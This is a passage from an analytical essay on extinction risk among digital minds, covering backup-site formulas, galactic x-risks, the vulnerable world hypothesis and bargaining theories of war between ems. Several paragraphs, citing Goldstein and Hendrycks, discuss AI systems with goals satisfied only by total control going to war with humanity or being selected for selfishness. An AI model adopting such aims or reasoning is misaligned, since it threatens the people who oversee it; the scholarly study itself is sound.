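A simple formula combines these dangers. Let K be the number of independent sites, q the chance that a war destroys any given site, and c the chance that a common cause destroys all of them. A site counts as destroyed only if nobody could restart any mind stored there. The formula gives the chance of total extinction only if the sites also include every place where biological humans live.

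Everyone dies if the common-cause loss happens, which has probability c. If it doesn't, everyone dies only if the war destroys all K sites separately, which has probability q^K. The total chance that the war kills everyone is therefore

c + (1 − c)q^K

This has the same form as the risk per period in Sandberg and Armstrong's backup model with a shared danger added, but it applies to a single war.

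The table below uses illustrative values. Each site has an even chance of surviving (q = 0.5), and one such war in 10,000 leads to a common-cause loss (c = 0.0001).

| Independent sites (K) | Chance that the war destroys every site separately (q^K) | Total chance that the war kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.11% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 100 | about 8 × 10^−29 % | 0.01% |

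Going from three sites to ten makes extinction over a hundred times less likely. Each extra site halves q^K but has no effect on c, and from the fourteenth site onwards c is the larger of the two. At a hundred sites, practically all the risk comes from c, so building another million would lower the total risk by less than one part in 10^26, whereas halving c would halve it. With only three sites, halving c would make hardly any difference, and the best protection would be to build a fourth.

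If wars are more destructive, it takes more sites for the risk to level off. With q at 0.9, ten sites leave a 35% chance of extinction, and it takes about 87 before losing them all separately is as unlikely as losing them all to a common cause. A hundred sites reduce the total risk to about 0.013%.

The formula also assumes that we know q. Suppose that nobody can tell before the war whether the sites' defences will work. If they do, the war destroys each site with probability 0.1, and if they don't, with probability 0.9. Both cases are equally likely, so any given site still has an even chance of surviving. But the chance that ten sites all fall is now the average of 0.1^10 and 0.9^10, or about 17%, compared with 0.1% before. The sites only need to rely on the same kind of defence and have it turn out to be bad, without any single event destroying them all. With a hundred sites, the same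 uncertainty adds only about 0.001 percentage points to the chance that they all fall, so building more sites does eventually help.

### Could people make the sites different?

An obvious reply is that engineers can partly control c. They could give sites different software, hardware and suppliers, and keep some backups disconnected from any network.

Using different software at different sites could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose a hundred sites all run on one system, and there is a 1% chance that an enemy finds a flaw that erases every site using it. If c stays at 0.0001 for all other common causes, the chance that the war kills everyone is about 1%. If half of the sites used a second system with its own separate 1% chance of such a flaw, an enemy would need to break both, and the total would fall to 0.02%. A third system would lower it to about 0.01%, nearly all from the other common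 causes. The reduction would probably be smaller with real systems, since an enemy able to break one would be more likely than average to break another, and engineers trained in the same way may make the same mistakes.

A population that includes biological humans already has some of this variety, since neither malicious code nor a disease could directly kill both humans and digital minds. If each could survive without the other, c would be lower than in a world with only one kind of mind.

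If minds ran on a variety of systems, engineers would have to write and maintain each one separately, and minds might find it hard to move between them. Digital workers are so cheap partly because one trained mind can run anywhere in unlimited numbers, and variety would give up that advantage.

Hanson's figures allow a rough estimate of how much output ems would lose by spreading out. If output per mind falls by a factor of 1.1 whenever a city's population halves, as it does for cities today, splitting a city of a trillion ems into sixteen equal ones would cut total output by about 32%. Splitting it into a hundred would cut output by about 47%, and no competitive economy would willingly accept either loss.

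But the split doesn't have to be equal. If 99% of the ems stayed in the big city and the rest moved to a hundred refuges, each refuge would hold 100 million. Its residents would be about 28% as productive as those in the city, but because there are so few of them, the economy would lose less than 1% of its output. The refuges would also need their own factories and power stations, which might cost considerably more than the lost output. A few bombs could still kill 99% of the population, but 10 billion minds would be left to start again. On these numbers, crowding does much more to increase the number killed in a war than to make extinction unavoidable. Someone would have to pay for the refuges, though, because the market would keep drawing their residents back to the city.

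Backups kept offline are even cheaper, because a stored mind uses no electricity. They are also safe from code that spreads over a network, which can't reach a disk in a vault. However, new copies have to be added to the vault from time to time, and malicious code could lie hidden in a mind's data for months before doing any damage, so the vault could fill up with infected copies. Keeping old copies would help, as would storing copies in a form that nobody can overwrite.

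An offline copy also goes out of date. An em that ran a thousand times faster than a human and made a backup every 30 days could lose about 82 years of experience if it had to restart from the last backup. That might be little better than dying for the em, but the age of the copy would hardly matter to the survival of digital minds in general.

*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* finds that, for ordinary data, adding copies does not help much unless they are also made more independent. Copies can be lost together if they share a format that becomes obsolete or depend on an organisation that runs out of money. The paper recommends detecting hidden faults quickly, automating repairs and making the copies more independent. The last two aims can conflict, because a flaw in a repair program with access to every copy could damage them all. Similarly, CrowdStrike's customers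 installed its software to protect their computers, and a faulty update crashed many of them at once.

It would also be hard to know whether the separation had worked. A society could test a refuge by disconnecting it for several years, which would probably reveal a missing spare part or a forgotten supplier. The test would be much less likely to reveal a flaw in the refuge's software that an enemy had found and was saving for a war.

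## The case that more settlements and more actors raise the risk

In the formula c + (1 − c)q^K, each new site lowers the risk until almost nothing remains except c, the chance of a common-cause loss. The formula assumes that c stays the same however many sites there are. But the people or digital minds living at a new site might build something that destroys all the other sites. If so, c would rise with each new site, and expansion could eventually make extinction more likely.

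*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) makes this argument about a civilisation that spans the galaxy. JordanStone, a doctoral student who posts under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that spreading out protects against many dangers, because a nuclear war or an asteroid could ruin only one planet and an exploding star could harm only nearby systems. The argument instead concerns "galactic x-risks", events that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size.

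One candidate is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, enough energy in a small volume might shift it to a more stable one, and the change would spread outwards at about the speed of light, destroying all matter it reached. Another is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. A third is a machine that travels between stars, copies itself from local materials and attacks every civilisation it finds. JordanStone takes this example from the novelist Charlie Stross, who pointed out that it would be enough for one civilisation to launch one such machine.

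### The formula for many actors

Suppose that M actors could each cause such a catastrophe, and that each does so with probability e in a given year. (Here e is a probability, not the mathematical constant in the population models above.) If the actors choose independently, the formula for cumulative risk applies with actors in place of years, and the chance that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is

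1 − (1 − e)^M

A thousand actors create as much risk in one year as one actor does in a thousand years. When M × e is far below 1, the risk is close to M × e, so doubling the number of actors roughly doubles the risk. The table uses e = 10^−12, or one in a trillion.

| Actors (M) | Chance of the catastrophe in one year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
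| 1 million | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100 billion | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 trillion | 63% | almost 100% |

These would be annual extinction risks if nobody could survive the catastrophe or restart a stored copy of a mind afterwards. Some of JordanStone's examples don't meet that condition. For example, probes that killed most civilisations and prevented new ones from arising would destroy most of the future's potential, but a few minds might hide from them.

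Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, replied to the essay with a model that combines this danger with the benefit of backups. In the model, each planet has a 10% chance each century of destroying only itself and a one in a million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors resettle planets that destroyed only themselves. The risk of losing everything is about 10% per century with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, and then rises as planets are added, reaching 63% with a million planets.

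Ord chose these numbers arbitrarily, to show how easily the risk could fall and then rise. On his figures, a civilisation would need about 105,000 planets before its risk returned to that of a single planet. Anyone using the model to argue for staying on Earth would have to assume either a much larger chance of destroying everything or a very large number of settled planets.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

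Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) had already applied the same reasoning to a single planet. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn might also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments couldn't remove such common materials or keep the secret for long, and hundreds of people might each destroy a city.

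Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the worst crimes, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People also have a wide range of motives. Most want ordinary things such as money and comfort, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

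Punishment would not deter these people, so it matters how many of them can get hold of the technology. Bostrom thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million. He estimates that halving their number might cut the risk from such technologies by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take thousands of attackers or one. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of three tenfold ranges, halving the number of potential attackers covers only about a third of one range on a logarithmic scale, which cuts the risk by about 10%. With six ranges, it cuts the risk by about 5%.

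M × e can be large even if no actor is malicious. Bostrom describes a "unilateralist's curse", in which actors with the same good aims judge a risky action differently. If any of them can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and with enough actors even a very unwise decision becomes likely. JordanStone thinks the most likely motive for causing a galactic catastrophe would be a wish to end enormous suffering. Accidents could also make M × e large. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the ingredients.

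Bostrom's hypothesis is much weaker than a prediction of extinction. He defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense and face hardly any risk of total extinction. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

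### Is there a weapon that could reach everyone?

The formula matters only if such a weapon can exist. JordanStone gives rough guesses for ten kinds of danger. In these guesses, self-replicating machines are certainly possible and 75% likely to be able to end a galactic civilisation. Vacuum decay would certainly end one but is only 50% likely to be possible. Strange matter is given a 20% chance of being possible and an 80% chance of being able to end a galactic civilisation. JordanStone concludes that at least one of the dangers is extremely likely to be real. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), JordanStone is less sure, and puts the probability that such dangers are real and sufficient to end a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

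A reader also objected to the figure for vacuum decay. The figure rested on a survey about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. JordanStone answered that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics permits. This seems too strong because, as the reader pointed out, physics can describe a black hole of 10^100 kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kilograms to build one from.

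The self-replicating machines are at least made from familiar ingredients, and an army of them would be the obvious choice for a war. Their ability to destroy everyone depends on whether attackers have the advantage over such distances, which is disputed. In 2025 JordanStone thought attackers did, but now leans towards thinking they don't.

This uncertainty limits the total risk. If there is a 50% chance that no weapon could reach everyone, then a trillion actors with e = 10^−12 face a 32% risk in the first year, and their total risk approaches 50% over time instead of 100%. After a century without a catastrophe, they could be almost certain that no weapon could reach everyone (leaving aside that nobody would be around to observe the other outcome). But this evidence would not be available to anyone deciding whether to settle the galaxy.

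### Would the actors choose independently?

Multiplying the actors' chances together assumes that they decide independently. If every star system ran the same AI and faced the same situation, they would all make the same choice, and a trillion of them would be hardly more likely to cause a catastrophe than one. JordanStone calls this lack of divergence one of the strongest reasons to doubt the danger. Civilisations might also reason their way to the same moral conclusions. They would only need to agree that nobody should run experiments or build weapons that could destroy everybody.

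However, making all the settlements alike would bring back the danger of a shared flaw, and settlements with different software may be more likely to have different aims. Ideally, the settlements would differ in almost everything but all be unwilling to use a weapon of this kind. It is unclear whether anyone could keep that trait fixed for millions of years while everything else changed.

### Would each actor become safer as the number grew?

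If e fell in proportion to the rise in M, the total risk would stay roughly the same. Ord calculates that 100 billion settled systems could keep their combined risk at 1% per century only if each had a risk below one in 10 trillion per century. He thinks a civilisation might get its total risk down to 1% within a few centuries, but is less sure that it could reduce the risk from each system that far. He adds that the actual risk has to be this small, but nobody needs to be 99.999999999% confident that it is.

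A civilisation that hoped to last forever would face a harder task. Sandberg and Armstrong require the risks in successive periods to add up to a finite total, so M × e has to fall faster than 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. If settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed, M grows with the cube of t, so e has to fall faster than 1/t^4. Each time the civilisation's age doubled, the risk from each actor would have to fall by a factor of more than sixteen, compared with more than two if the number of actors were fixed.

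There are some reasons to expect e to fall. Smaller actors have fewer resources, and triggering vacuum decay might take at least the energy of a star. If a thousand governments shared one star, none of them could do it alone. A richer civilisation could also spend more on prevention. But people usually make dangerous technologies safer by studying accidents, and nobody could study an accident that killed everyone. JordanStone points out that distance would also make it harder for settlements to supervise one another.

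### A trillion minds need not be a trillion actors

M is the number of actors able to start the catastrophe, which could be far smaller than the number of minds. A trillion digital minds under one effective government could count as a single actor. Ord suspects that a well-governed star system is safer than its most reckless citizen would make it, because its government can restrain them, whereas a galaxy without a common government is only as safe as its most reckless system. Doubling the population of one system might then add nothing to the risk, while doubling the number of independent systems would double it.

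The government would have to be very effective, though. If one in a million of those minds belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the residual would have a million members. Suppose each had access to the weapon and tried to use it once a year. To keep the annual risk below one in 10,000, the government could let through at most one attempt in 10 billion. No police force has come close to this. It would be much easier to keep nearly all the minds away from the weapon.

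Digital minds might make that possible. Whoever runs the computers can decide whether a mind in a virtual world controls anything outside it. Ord suggests people could flourish in virtual worlds without any way to affect the rest of the universe. A trillion such minds would add no actors apart from whoever maintained the machines.

Copying makes it harder to say how many actors there are. A billion copies of a careful mind would probably all behave carefully, so they would be much less dangerous than a billion strangers, but a billion copies of a destructive mind could make a billion attempts at destruction. The number of actors can also change quickly in a war. If a government of a trillion minds split into two armed sides, one actor would become two, and each would have a new reason to use its weapons.

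### Governance before settlement

JordanStone argues that people should not leave for other stars until they have a system of government able to prevent such catastrophes. This government would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would also have to know every route to a catastrophe and be able to observe and stop anyone who started down one. If alien civilisations emerged, it would need to absorb them or cooperate with them. JordanStone remarks that this comes close to a description of God, and that such a government may require a superintelligent AI.

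Part of the argument for acting beforehand is that a later response could come too late. Bostrom notes that international agreements can take decades and that a reliable surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning. Distances between stars make the delay worse. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so an order to stop an experiment there would take more than four years to arrive, and anyone who was going to stop it in time would have to be there already.

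One commenter on the essay expected the problem to be fairly easy to solve, for instance by sending AI monitors with the settlers to enforce the law. A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* on the forum LessWrong, where it was also posted, argued that superintelligence would almost certainly arrive before an interstellar civilisation and would govern it from the start. The reader also thought distributed backups could restore anything lost to local damage. JordanStone replied that the first mission might leave before superintelligence arrived and begin an uncontrolled expansion. Faster ships could probably catch up with it, but the settlers might refuse to be governed. Backups would not help if the damage spread to them too.

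The reader's first point seems stronger than this reply suggests. A first colony would probably take a long time to grow powerful enough to threaten a galaxy, which would leave time to send a government after it. That is a reason to expect governance to arrive in time, but it doesn't contradict JordanStone's argument that governance is necessary.

Other proposals would make a perfect government less necessary. Ord suggests settlements without people, which could collect energy for later use, or settlements where people live well with simple technology. He also favours a common constitution that would forbid settlements from attacking each other or preparing weapons to do so, though this would not prevent accidents. JordanStone proposes that no civilisation be allowed to own enough resources to cause a catastrophe. An enforcer with far greater resources could uphold the limit, but it might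 become corrupt or cause a catastrophe itself. Civilisations could instead agree to restrain any that broke the limit. With billions of civilisations, however, some would probably pool their resources anyway, and together they could have enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The cost to freedom

Even on one planet, the controls Bostrom considers are extreme. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI examines the recordings in real time, and officers send police or drones if anything looks suspicious. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Bostrom doesn't recommend it outright, and he warns that it could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show that another way of life was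 better.

Permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe, so its risk has to be weighed against that of extinction. Suppose that a government strong enough to remove the danger entirely has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as extinction. If the annual risk of extinction without that government is 0.1%, as with a billion actors in the table, the cumulative risk passes 5% after about 51 years. With a million actors, this takes about 51,000 years. Waiting for a better form of government would therefore be too dangerous for a civilisation with billions of actors, though not for one with few.

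Delaying settlement also has a downside. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* cites a calculation by the astrobiologist Milan Ćirković that about 10^46 people per century could exist if humans settled the local supercluster of galaxies, but questions whether their lives would be worth living. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the writer Phil Torres, rejects such gloomy pictures of life in space. It argues that the greater danger is that people will take the sceptics too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future. But stars will shine for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would lose only a tiny share of that future, as long as settlement eventually went ahead.

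JordanStone would also require the government to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, since a civilisation trapped in such suffering might be worse than none. One suggestion is a back door that would allow a galactic catastrophe if the government failed. The back door would need a working means of killing everyone, and the government would have to guard it from anyone who wanted to use it for another reason.

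## Whether digital minds would go to war, and how often

All three views of extinction risk require an estimate of how often digital minds would fight. The annual extinction risk from war is roughly the number of wars per year times the chance that a given war kills everyone. If that chance is one in 10,000, one war every thousand years gives an annual risk of one in 10 million, while one war every year gives one in 10,000. Nobody has observed a war between digital minds, so an estimate has to start from theories of why anyone fights.

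### Why a better deal than war usually exists

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides value. He starts from a simple bargaining model. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting.

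More generally, let w be A's chance of winning, and let d_A and d_B be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. If neither side likes gambling, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

w − d_A and w + d_B

The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the two sides' costs. Digital minds could narrow the range, because backups would make dying in a war much less serious. If the costs fell from 10 to 1 on each side, only splits giving A between 59 and 61 would be better for both than war. A peaceful settlement would still exist, but the two sides could more easily miss it. The costs might not fall that far, though. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects that ems would not need to fear death but would still fear the destruction a war causes.

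Fearon's argument covers leaders who bear the losses from their decisions. He sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others die, although he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. This problem could be worse among digital minds. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because a ruler could run faster than everyone else and fill trusted posts with short-lived copies. A ruler with a backup in a safe place might start a war at hardly any personal risk.

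The model also assumes that neither side would rather gamble on winning everything than accept a fair share. Fearon thinks few leaders have been so willing to gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception. An AI system trained from scratch might have a goal that only total control could satisfy. If A saw anything less than the whole prize as worthless, it would prefer a 60% chance of winning the war to a guaranteed 70% of the prize.

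Even so, most disputes should have a peaceful solution. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fail to reach it: they hide information from each other, and they can't trust each other's promises. He thinks disputes over something indivisible could also cause war, but finds this explanation less compelling. *The puzzle of war*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds irrational leaders and "unreasonable" preferences to the list.

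### Hidden strengths

Suppose A thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, but B thinks its own chance is 70%. A will insist on at least 50 and B on at least 60, so no split of 100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, which raises the question of why it doesn't share what it knows.

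The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan is one of his examples. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win. The Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved, but the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese government that boasted about its soldiers. If Japan had revealed its plan of attack, it might have convinced the Russians, but it would also have helped them defeat the plan.

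Ems could get around this with a device that Hanson calls a safe. Each side puts a temporary copy of one of its members into a sealed computer, where the copies can talk freely, but only one bit of information comes out. A copy of a Japanese general could have shown the whole plan to a copy of a Russian general, who would then have answered yes or no to whether Russia should make concessions. The Russians could have trusted the answer because it came from one of their own, and they would have learned nothing else about the plan.

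But the copy inside the safe would need to know that the evidence was real. Hanson also expects ems to spend time in simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so a visiting general might inspect an army that didn't exist. Both sides would need sensors they trusted and a computer that neither had tampered with.

Inspection would be harder still with minds that engineers had trained from scratch. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power. The two sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and scores on AI tests don't translate into chances of victory. A trained network's code also doesn't reveal how it will pursue its goals, because its plans emerge from training. Goldstein expects some humans to assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so to put humanity's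 chance of victory at 100%. If the AI systems thought they had a 40% chance, the humans would demand at least 90 and the AI systems at least 30, again with costs of 10 each.

Two groups of ems would avoid several of these problems, because each would know from its own experience how ems think and what can destroy them. So Goldstein's argument is a better reason to expect war between different kinds of minds than between minds of the same kind. It also suggests some of these wars could be civil wars. Goldstein notes that civil wars account for most wars and casualties today, and thinks AI systems would have a powerful incentive to start one if humans enslaved them.

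Copying could give minds another reason to fight. Fearon points out that states sometimes fight over minor interests to avoid looking weak in later disputes, and this is one explanation for the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam. If one of a billion copies gave in to a threat, everyone would learn something about how the other copies would respond. A group of copies might therefore fight over something trivial to protect the reputation of all its members.

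The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* concludes that more common knowledge about AI capabilities would probably make war less likely, but warns that a country might become more worried after learning what its rival could do. This could easily happen if the rival was about to become much stronger.

### Promises without an enforcer

Two sides can agree about everything and still fight if neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so, and threatening to retaliate doesn't help because the victim would be dead.

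For example, suppose A's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks first and 45% if B does. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, A can expect 65 from a surprise attack and B can expect 45. These add up to 110, so any split of the 100 at stake leaves at least one side tempted to attack. If each side would lose only 1, a gap of just over two percentage points between A's two chances would be enough to cause the same problem.

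Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about this advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July. He thinks it usually makes other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the bargaining range. The advantage could be unusually large among digital minds if, as Eckersley and Sandberg fear, an attacker could take over its victim's computers and use them to run its own soldiers.

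Rapid growth can also lead to war. Suppose the prize yields 100 a year for ten years, whoever wins a war keeps it from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A has a 60% chance of winning this year, but B is growing quickly and will cut this to 20% by next year. If A fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590. If A waits, B can expect 0.8 × 900 − 10 = 710 from fighting next year, so A cannot count on getting more than 190 of the remaining 900. Even if B gave up all of this year's 100, A would get at most 290 by waiting. A therefore attacks. Both sides would have preferred an agreement giving A 600 and B 400 over the ten years, but nothing would stop B from breaking it next year.

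Hanson thinks an em economy might double in size every few weeks. If two em states started out equal, and one doubled every three weeks and the other every four, the first would be about twenty times as large after a year. A country growing at 4% a year today would need about 310 years to gain the same lead over a rival growing at 3%. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational states may still be able to bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, so sudden jumps may be the most dangerous. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* makes a similar point about human states: very fast technological progress could leave them with no peaceful arrangement that all would want to maintain, for instance by making it impossible to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

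Concessions can shift power. Goldstein's examples are strategically valuable territory and an AI system's right to improve itself. Computer processors would create the same problem. If A gave B some of its data centres to settle a dispute, B could use them to run more soldiers and engineers, and then demand further concessions.

Digital minds might also be able to make promises that humans can't. An em state could let a rival test a copy of the em state's commander in thousands of staged situations to see whether the commander would ever launch a surprise attack. The test would show what the commander intended, but the state could replace the commander the next day, so one test would not be enough.

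*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) proposes permanent inspection by joint teams of copies from each side. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering, and all members would see the same evidence. They could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to pass on military secrets. The program would also regularly reset them to an earlier saved state. Any member could warn the world of a violation. This would go much further than any arms inspection between human states. It would work best if both sides set it up before either had a large lead, since a state already winning would have little reason to let inspectors in.

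Failed promises also affect how far a war spreads. In one of Goldstein's examples, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. It therefore makes sense for a side to hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that its enemy will too. Human enemies can often build that confidence around obvious limits, such as coastlines or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Digital minds might have no equivalent limits, particularly if soldiers and civilians ran on the same machines.

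### Disputes that allow no compromise

Fearon argues that rivals could in principle share even a prize that seems impossible to divide, by taking turns, paying each other off or drawing lots. He mentions that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Such arrangements usually fail for reasons other than the prize being indivisible. For example, the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and the rivals could not have taken turns because the Spanish would never have accepted alternating kings.

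Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. If A and B can't divide the prize, they could hold a lottery that gave A a 60% chance of getting it. A could then expect 60 and B 40, each 10 more than from war. But if A lost, it would have nothing and could still expect 50 from fighting. The lottery would prevent war only if something forced the loser to accept the result.

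Conflicts over values could be harder to settle. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, an 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg imagines a civilisation of radical negative utilitarians, who care above all about ending suffering. They would have a reason to take resources from a neighbour whose way of life caused pain, even if the neighbour insisted that it was improving things on average. Offering them territory or money might not help, because they would object to what the neighbour did with whatever it kept. If they believed that the neighbour's minds would suffer for as long as they ran, they would object to the neighbour existing at all.

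Even then, the two sides might reach a deal. The neighbour could let inspectors look for suffering and change the minds that suffered most. It could also pause and store the disputed minds, which isn't possible with humans. The negative utilitarians would also have to count any suffering the war itself caused. War would be much more likely if they thought they could win quickly and painlessly, or that the neighbour would resume its old practices as soon as the inspectors left.

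How often such disputes arose would depend on how much digital minds differed from one another. Hanson told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that ems would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, and that most would be copies of a few hundred highly productive people. This is only partly reassuring, because humans have fought many wars over religion and ideology. Minds that engineers had designed or trained could differ much more.

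### Loyal groups

Shulman's main argument is that competition among ems would favour "superorganisms", groups of related ems whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save a worker's mind at its most alert, run a new copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. It could also test different kinds of training on thousands of copies and keep only the best. If competition pushed wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let these groups outbid everyone else for computers.

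He then imagines two powers. Either could completely destroy the other in a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, so they would have a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, the losses would be no worse than the deletions it carries out every day, and it could use what it captured to build new hardware.

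In the bargaining model, a superorganism has a very low d (what it loses by fighting). If A were a superorganism and its d fell from 10 to 1, the smallest share it would accept would rise from 50 to 59. If both sides were superorganisms, a disagreement of more than two percentage points about their chances of winning could rule out a peaceful settlement.

But losing 90% of its hardware would weaken the superorganism, even if its members didn't mind dying. If its economy doubled every three weeks, it would take about ten weeks to recover without captured hardware. A third power that stayed out of the war could grow tenfold in that time and might then attack it. Shulman's example has only two powers, so winning removes the only threat, but with several powers even a superorganism would have a reason to be careful about going to war.

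Hanson also doubts that such groups would grow very large. In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he points out that values are usually more unified within one organism's brain than across a family or species, and within a team or firm than across a nation. Copies doing different jobs would learn different things and might come to want different things. Finding and correcting these differences could take a lot of resources. A group could avoid this by relying on short-lived copies of a single mind, but it would lose what the copies had learned. Hanson thinks property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits with fewer resources. This seems right for ordinary work, but contracts need an enforcer, and powers that are close to war usually don't have one in common.

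In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects a weaker form of group loyalty. All the copies of one original human form a clan, and ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families. The thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. The abstract of his 2014 chapter, *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?*, adds that ems base their identity less on individual traits and more on their team. If teams mixed members of different clans, ems would have a reason to avoid war between clans, because it would break up their teams. They would also have a reason to avoid war between cities, because it might force members of the same clan to fight each other.

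Hanson's predictions about war among ems are mixed. He expects ems to be poor, which suggests more war, but he expects most to be mentally over 50, which suggests less. He also expects them to live in big cities, which suggests fewer small wars but more big ones.

Loyal groups could have the same effect as big cities. A hundred independent groups form 4,950 pairs that might fight. If they merged into ten groups, there would be only 45 pairs, so wars would become rarer unless each pair became at least 110 times as likely to fight. But each side would be ten times as large, and more willing to accept losses if its members were loyal enough to die for it. Merging could still raise the risk of extinction if the few remaining wars were much more destructive.

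Loyalty to a group also need not extend to outsiders. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that species selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, and that the same could be true of AI systems. Millions or billions of generations of AI could pass in one human lifetime, so such selection could work quickly. Shulman thinks groups could prevent their members' values from drifting by regularly replacing the members with copies of an earlier saved state. That would preserve peaceful values as well as aggressive ones, as long as peaceful groups weren't losing out to aggressive ones in the meantime.

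### A thousand years of politics in one

The bargaining model can identify conditions that make war more likely, but it cannot predict when a particular war will start. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. This supports assigning war a probability per year, though that probability could change with the number of powers or the speed of growth.

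But digital minds running at a thousand times human speed, like Hanson's typical em, would experience far more than a year in each calendar year. Suppose that the risk of a major war is 0.1% per year of experienced time (a figure chosen for illustration). If ambitions, quarrels and changes of government all sped up equally, one calendar year would contain a thousand years of politics. The chance of at least one war in that year would be

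1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%

Industry and travel would not necessarily speed up as much as thought, because faster minds don't make metal cool faster or ships cross oceans sooner. Hanson argues that mental speed would add little to economic growth, and that an em economy would grow quickly mainly because factories could produce workers as fast as they produced other equipment. If the world economy now doubles about every 20 years and an em economy doubled every four weeks, the em economy would grow about 260 times as fast. A war risk that scaled with the rate of economic growth would then be about 23% per calendar year.

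Wars might also need some steps that hardly speed up at all. A risk of 0.1% a year means an average wait of about a thousand years. If politics accounted for 900 of those years and physical preparations for the other 100, making politics a thousand times faster would cut the wait only to about 101 years, nearly all of it due to physical preparations.

| What sets the pace of war | Speed-up | Chance of a war in one calendar year |
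|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | none | 0.1% |
| Politics 1,000 times faster, preparations unchanged | about 10 | about 1% |
| Economic growth | about 260 | about 23% |
| Experienced time | 1,000 | about 63% |

The last row is probably too high for wars that require new armies and weapons. But if both sides were already armed, a quarrel could turn into a war very quickly. A crisis that felt like two weeks to ems would last about 20 minutes for biological humans, who would have almost no time to intervene. By their own sense of time, the ems would have as long to negotiate as human diplomats do now, and much longer if they had to wait for a physical weapon to arrive.

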